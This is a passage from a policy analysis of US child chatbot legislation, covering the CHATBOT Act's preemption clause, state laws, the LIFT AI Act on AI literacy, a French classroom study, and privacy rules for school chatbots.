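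Google has put Gemini into search, email and office software, so a law that covered only standalone chatbots would miss many of the places where a teenager might use it. The April text of the CHATBOT Act has the same weakness because of its primary function test.

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that several states had considered very similar bills, with careful wording about when a company must treat someone as a minor. Hawaii's bill used "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty". Arizona's protections applied only to "an account holder who is a minor". One critic called the wording a "technical loophole". Some safety advocates told Transformer that a company could escape such rules even if it knew that a user was probably a minor, for example if the user had never registered an account.

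The critics have a good point about Arizona, where a 12-year-old could lose the protections by not logging in. Hawaii's test is harder to judge because "reasonable certainty" could cover a user who keeps mentioning seventh grade. The test is still narrower than the CHATBOT Act's, which includes implied knowledge. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, also objected to these provisions, but for different reasons.

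Hawaii has since enacted its Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act. According to LaCasse, Hawaii was the latest state to pass a chatbot safety law as of July.

The industry sometimes supports strict rules. OpenAI supported SB 1119, one of the strictest laws in the country, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools", Lecher reported. The company already had teen protections and parental alerts, so the law may cost it less than a small competitor. That gives OpenAI a commercial reason to support the law, though the alerts could still save a child's life.

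Google has also set out what it wants from Congress. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes that federal law require:

- guidelines for AI interactions with minors, based on evidence;
- disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient;
- a ban on gamified rewards;
- "pause-and-direct" protocols for questions related to self-harm.

This is stricter on rewards than the CHATBOT Act, which would let a parent with a family account turn them back on. But Google's list does not include parental consent or a record of conversations, the two duties that would require the biggest changes to its products.

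### What section 9 would displace

Section 9 of the Senate text would preempt, or override, a related state law "only to the extent" that it conflicts with the Act. Courts generally find a conflict when a company can't obey both laws, or when the state law would obstruct Congress's goals. A state law that only requires more than the federal law is usually not preempted.

The section then adds that nothing in the Act prohibits a state from enacting a law that provides "greater protection to children" than the Act does. Because the preemption rule is "subject to" this exception, a stricter state law for children should survive even if a company argues that it conflicts with the Act.

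Section 9 also leaves federal and state student privacy laws in place, so a school that uses a chatbot would still have to follow its state's rules on pupils' records.

Neither of the Senate Commerce Committee's two announcements on August 5 mentions a change to section 9. On the same day, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking the committee, in *Comments on AI Markup* (2026), for a single national standard in its online safety bills. This suggests the committee had not changed the CHATBOT Act to bar stricter state laws, though the substitute may have changed section 9 in smaller ways.

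### Why the clause is weaker for teens

The Act defines a child as someone under 13, so its exception for state laws that give greater protection to children does not cover a law that protects a 15-year-old. A court would probably apply this definition because the bill uses "child or teen" elsewhere to refer to both, although the sponsors may have used "children" loosely in the exception.

A stricter state law on teens would still stand unless it conflicted with the Act, but the state would lose the extra defense against a company's claim that the two conflict.

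California's alerts show how this would usually work. Suppose a 15-year-old in Fresno with an ordinary teen account tells a companion chatbot that he plans to kill himself.

1. SB 1119 requires the company to alert his parents.
2. As Cruz described the August version of the Act, the company must refer the boy to crisis resources, but has to notify a parent only if he has a family account.
3. The company can obey both laws by giving him the crisis number and alerting his parents.
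4. The company might argue that Congress wanted ordinary accounts to be private. But no provision that the sponsors have described forbids an alert, so the argument would probably fail.

California's rule would therefore remain in force, even though the boy is a teen. If he were ten, he would need a family account, and both laws would require the company to contact his parents.

New York's law is a harder case. Hochul said it would stop chatbots from keeping "sensitive information about a minor's physical and mental health", but the full record that a family account would give parents under the Act could include messages about panic attacks or an eating disorder.

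A company might solve this by deleting the messages from the chatbot's memory and keeping a separate copy for the parent. But if New York's rule also covered that copy, the company could not obey both laws. The Act would then override New York's rule to that extent for a 16-year-old with a family account, and her parent could read the messages.

For a 12-year-old, New York could argue that the Act does not override its rule because the rule gives children greater protection. A court would have to decide whether privacy protects a child better than letting a parent read about her panic attacks. If New York won, a 12-year-old would have more privacy from her parents than a 16-year-old, the opposite of what most experts on adolescence would recommend.

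Congress could fix much of this by changing "children" to "children and teens" in section 9. It should also specify whether states may limit the record that parents see. Otherwise, the broader exception would only extend the same dispute to teens.

### A national ceiling or a floor?

Section 9 mostly makes the Act a floor, so states may add stricter rules. Business groups and some think tanks want a ceiling, which would bar stricter state rules. The Reason Foundation argues that any chatbot law Congress passes should be a ceiling, so that companies don't face different obligations in each state. It would also rather encourage companies to offer family accounts than punish those that don't.

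The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the committee that a patchwork of state laws discourages small businesses from adopting technology. The Chamber would prefer a general privacy law, the SECURE Data Act. It wants public agencies, rather than lawsuits by families, to enforce the rules, and would keep a role for state attorneys general. A federal law that followed this approach and blocked stricter state rules could end the right to sue that California families have under SB 243.

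The cost of complying with different state laws depends on what they require. If one state requires a reminder every hour and another requires one every three hours, a company can show it every hour everywhere. Requirements for age checks, audits or banned features are more expensive, because a company may have to redesign its product or run a separate version for one state. A start-up with 3,000 users might instead block minors in a state such as New York.

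Many state officials and child safety groups want states to remain free to pass stricter laws. Washington state Representative Lisa Callan, who sponsored HB 2225, agreed that national consistency would be better but said "we can't wait", according to PYMNTS. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, offers state lawmakers a model bill and help with passing it. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general urged Congress not to block state AI laws.

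COPPA's record is a strong argument for their side. Congress has never raised the age limit it set in 1998, while California passed SB 243 in 2025 and a much stricter law less than a year later. If Congress makes a mistake in a law that bars stricter state rules, every state is bound by it until Congress acts again.

A federal ceiling would be easier to defend if the federal rules were as thorough as the state rules they replaced. The Act's rules are less thorough, because even with the August duties they put few limits on what a chatbot may write. If the Act became a ceiling in that form, a teenager in New York could lose her state's protection against chatbots that act as romantic partners and have a parental consent requirement instead.

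Congress could still standardize the parts that benefit most from uniformity, such as age signals from phones and the wording of the "not a person" label, while leaving states free to ban dangerous features or let families sue. Companies would save some of the cost of complying with differing state laws, but they would still have to pay to adapt their chatbots to different bans.

### The wider effort to limit state AI laws

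The dispute over section 9 is part of a larger fight over federal limits on state AI laws. In 2025, Cruz supported a plan to stop states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by a vote of 99–1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for national legislation to override many of them.

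The administration's executive order exempted state child safety protections from its proposed legislation to override state laws. In March 2026, a White House framework endorsed parental controls and protections for minors against sexual and self-harm content. The administration has asked Congress not to preempt state rules that protect children from harmful chatbots, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). Section 9 is consistent with that position, at least for children under 13.

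Congress has since considered broader limits. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the preemption would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models".

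Most chatbot laws regulate a finished product, so that phrase probably would not cover them. New York's ban on AI romantic partners, for example, applies to what a company offers minors. The phrase is more likely to cover SB 1119's testing and audit requirements, because a company could argue that they affect how it develops the model behind the chatbot.

A Senate draft goes further in some ways. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Reuters report that negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws.

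Other bills could affect state chatbot laws more directly. MultiState warns that the GUARD Act might preempt some of them. According to *US House child safety plan shows movement on preemption, ‘knowledge’* (Whitford, 2026), House Republicans appear to have softened the preemption clause in their KIDS Act before it passed.

Neither the House draft nor the Senate draft appears to have become law by early December. If either did, section 9 would not protect state laws from it, because section 9 only limits what the CHATBOT Act itself displaces. If Senate leaders put the Act into a larger AI package, state lawmakers would need to read the preemption clause of the whole package.

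## The LIFT AI Act and teaching about AI in schools

On April 28, 2026, the day the CHATBOT Act was introduced, Schiff introduced a second bill on children and AI with Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota. The Literacy in Future Technologies Artificial Intelligence Act (LIFT AI Act, S. 4414) would support research into how schools should teach pupils about AI. It would not regulate chatbots or the companies that make them.

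### What the bill would fund

The U.S. Senate's *Literacy in Future Technologies Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) defines AI literacy as the age-appropriate knowledge and ability to use AI effectively, "critically interpret outputs", solve problems in a world with AI, and reduce risks.

The National Science Foundation could make competitive awards to universities and nonprofits to develop lessons, teaching materials, teacher training and ways to assess what pupils have learned. School staff could take part in the training, but a public school district probably could not apply for an award on its own.

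The bill does not specify an amount of funding. It lets the foundation make awards through existing programs, so Congress could pass it without increasing the foundation's budget. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) did not estimate how much a 2024 version might lead Congress to spend. By contrast, the NSF AI Education Act, a separate House bill, would authorize $1.1 billion a year from 2027 through 2031, according to CBO.

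The bill also does not require any school to teach the lessons, so Fred Humphries of Microsoft overstated its effect when he said it would ensure that AI literacy is part of every student's education. States can require the lessons themselves. A new Maryland law will bring AI literacy into public school classrooms (Michelle, 2026, *Maryland Moves To Make AI Literacy A Requirement For Public School Students*).

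### Where the bill stands

Representatives Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, and Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, introduced the House version (H.R. 5584) in September 2025. The House Science Committee approved it 34–1 in June 2026, according to the committee's Republicans.

The LIFT AI Act then stalled in the House, where none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House then left Washington until after the November elections (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*). The Senate version went to the Commerce Committee, which did not take it up at its August 5 meeting on children's online safety.

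Neither version appears to have passed either chamber as of early December, and both will lapse when this Congress ends if they do not become law. A House committee approved the 2024 version that September, according to FastDemocracy's *LIFT AI Act* (2024), but it never became law.

### The case for teaching children

Randi Weingarten of the AFT teachers' union wants children to be "critical thinkers" about AI instead of "passive consumers". Her statement appears in the announcement from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff, Rounds Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Bolster Artificial Intelligence Literacy* (2026). Most of the other supporters quoted there talk about preparing pupils for jobs. The bill's opening statement of policy also focuses on the workforce and competition with foreign adversaries, and does not mention companion chatbots.

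The best safety argument for the LIFT AI Act is that children will use chatbots that parental controls don't cover. Under the April text of the CHATBOT Act, a 15-year-old could still use a chatbot without logging in, talk to the assistant inside a social network, or borrow a friend's phone. The parental controls also end at 18. If a teacher had taught him how chatbots flatter people, he could use that knowledge in all of these situations. But the LIFT AI Act would let researchers and schools decide whether lessons cover flattery.

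Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and HP have endorsed the LIFT AI Act. The bill places no requirements on them, and lessons in using AI effectively may bring them customers. Schools need not reject the lessons for that reason, but they should find out whether a company helped write them.

The AWARE Act, a House bill from Representative Erin Houchin, deals with safety more directly. It would have the FTC produce educational materials for parents, teachers and minors on using chatbots safely, according to Congress.wiki (2025).

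### Would knowledge protect an attached child?

A child can know what a chatbot is and still depend on it. A boy might explain to his class that a chatbot predicts words, then stay up until 2 a.m. talking to one because he has no one else to talk to about his day. Megan Garcia testified that the company behind the chatbots her son used had designed them "to seem human, to gain trust", K-12 Dive reported.

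In Kim, Xie and Yang's study, adolescents who preferred a friend-like chatbot also reported more stress and weaker relationships. Lessons about AI may therefore be least effective at protecting the pupils most at risk.

A lesson might work better before a child becomes attached to a chatbot. It could also help students notice when a friend has stopped talking to anyone but a chatbot. Both ideas are reasonable, but the main classroom study of AI literacy did not test them.

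### What a two-hour workshop changed

That study, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), compared 76 pupils who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not. All were in grades 8 and 9, typically aged 13 to 15, at one French middle school.

The workshop explained how chatbots generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Pupils discussed common faults in chatbot answers, then practiced improving prompts in small groups. Two days later, they had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Without telling the pupils, the researchers had left important details out of half the prompts.

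| What pupils did | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt with missing details | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a prompt with missing details | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The workshop group was also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct and scored modestly higher on the science problems. The difference in follow-up questions is the most impressive result, because pupils who keep asking are less likely to accept a poor answer.

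The results for accepting prompts are less clear. The study found no statistically significant difference between the workshop's effects on good and bad prompts, so the workshop may have made pupils warier of every suggested prompt.

The study has other weaknesses. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, and another 19 who did not finish all six problems. The study does not show whether the effect lasted longer than two days.

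The study's scope matters more than these flaws in the debate over companion chatbots. Clerc and colleagues did not try to teach pupils to spot flattery or decide when not to use AI, and they did not measure whether pupils could do so. The study is decent evidence that a short lesson can improve how pupils use a chatbot for schoolwork, but it doesn't show that lessons protect lonely teenagers.

Pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict how they behaved in the test. A school that only asks pupils whether they understand chatbots could therefore wrongly conclude that a lesson worked.

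Training for teachers has a similar problem. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that evaluations of such training rely largely on self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. They trained 87 educators in higher education, then examined more than 17,000 messages from the 214 chatbots the educators built. The educators' testing did not match how people used the chatbots. The same could happen in a school if a teacher tested a history chatbot only with history questions and a pupil asked it about a breakup.

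The LIFT AI Act could pay for better evidence, because it covers methods of evaluation as well as lessons. Researchers could randomly assign classes to lessons on flattery and emotional dependence, then check six months later whether pupils used companion apps less or were more willing to tell an adult about a worrying chat.

### How the two bills differ

The LIFT AI Act is meant to teach pupils and teachers about AI, while the CHATBOT Act would require companies to offer parental controls for AI chatbots.

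| | LIFT AI Act | CHATBOT Act (April text) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on | Pupils and teachers | Companies and parents |
| Main tool | Research awards for lessons and training | Family accounts, parental consent and locked settings |
| Duties for chatbot companies | None | Enforced by the FTC and state attorneys general |
| A 15-year-old whose parent never responds | Can still learn about chatbots if his school teaches the lessons | Cannot open an account if the company knows his age |
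| Timing | No deadline for making awards | Takes effect one year after enactment |

Schiff and the AFT support both bills, and the two are compatible. A locked time limit works even when a tired 13-year-old forgets what she learned in class, and the lesson may help when she uses a chatbot that has no limit. But the LIFT AI Act would be a poor substitute for rules on companies, because it could take years to reach classrooms and children should not have to resist a product designed to keep them talking.

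### The rules for a school's own chatbot

The CHATBOT Act would not cover many school chatbots, leaving them to other laws, because the April text applies only to public-facing services and excludes products limited to education. The bill also does not change two federal privacy laws, COPPA and the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), which governs student records.

| How pupils get the chatbot | Does the CHATBOT Act apply? | Main privacy rules |
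|---|---|---|
| The school supplies a tutor that only teaches algebra | Probably not, because it is an educational product | FERPA, state student privacy laws, and COPPA for children under 13 |
| The school supplies a general chatbot that only its pupils can open | Probably not, because it is not public-facing | The same |
| A teacher asks pupils to open accounts on a public chatbot | Yes | The Act and COPPA, plus FERPA for any school records involved |

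FERPA lets parents inspect a school's records about their child and generally requires the school to get their consent before disclosing those records. A school can still share records without consent with a company that provides a service under the school's direct control. If a chat log counts as an education record, a parent could ask to see it, but the school would have up to 45 days to show it, while a parent with a family account could read it directly.

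For children under 13, FTC guidance allows a school to give COPPA consent in place of a parent if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. The Senate text of the CHATBOT Act has no similar provision for teens. If a teacher wanted 30 pupils aged 15 to open accounts on a public chatbot, the company would need consent from 30 families. A pupil who had reached a daily time limit before class might also be locked out of the lesson's chatbot activity.

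These privacy laws mainly govern data, not what a chatbot writes to a pupil. State laws that govern a chatbot's replies often leave schools out. Washington's and Oregon's exempt educational tools, according to K-12 Dive. Hawley has said his GUARD Act would not affect schools that use chatbots for education, but Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, told K-12 Dive that tutoring chatbots with a persona could still fall into a "gray area" under bills like his.

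The exemptions make sense for a program that drills fractions but are harder to justify for a general chatbot, which can discuss suicide on a school laptop as easily as on a phone. The North Carolina couple suing Google allege that Gemini harmed their daughter when she used it on a school laptop. Families like theirs can still sue under ordinary liability law, but the CHATBOT Act might not give regulators any new power to act in such cases. Congress could close much of this gap by applying the August duties on suicide and obscene material to school chatbots, without requiring family accounts in class.

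### What school superintendents want

AASA, the school superintendents' association, is "generally supportive" of the CHATBOT Act but has delayed a formal endorsement until the full Senate votes. In *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Kids' Online Safety Legislation* (2026), AASA says that any law on student data and privacy should require companies to get a district's permission before they put AI into schools. It also wants schools to have the same ability as parents to set privacy and safety protections during school.

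The April text of the CHATBOT Act neither requires a district's permission for chatbots in school software nor gives schools the same controls as parents. Requiring permission is sensible, because otherwise a company could add a chatbot to software that pupils already use before the district had decided whether it was safe. Giving schools the same controls as parents would be more complicated. If a school needed a longer time limit for a project and a parent wanted a shorter one, the law would have to specify whose choice applied, perhaps by giving pupils separate school accounts.

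AASA also opposes preemption and wants federal law to set a minimum, so that states can add protections as they learn more about AI's benefits and harms.

### Limits in New York City and Los Angeles

In September 2026, the two largest US school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI, Education Week reported. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

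A ban may give a district time to choose safer products and train teachers, but it could also make AI literacy harder to teach. In the French workshop, pupils learned partly by questioning a chatbot and correcting its answers. A teacher in Los Angeles could use printed chatbot replies instead, though nobody has shown that this works just as well.

School bans also do little to limit children's chatbot use at home. A 12-year-old in New York City who cannot use a chatbot in class can still open a companion app on her phone after school.
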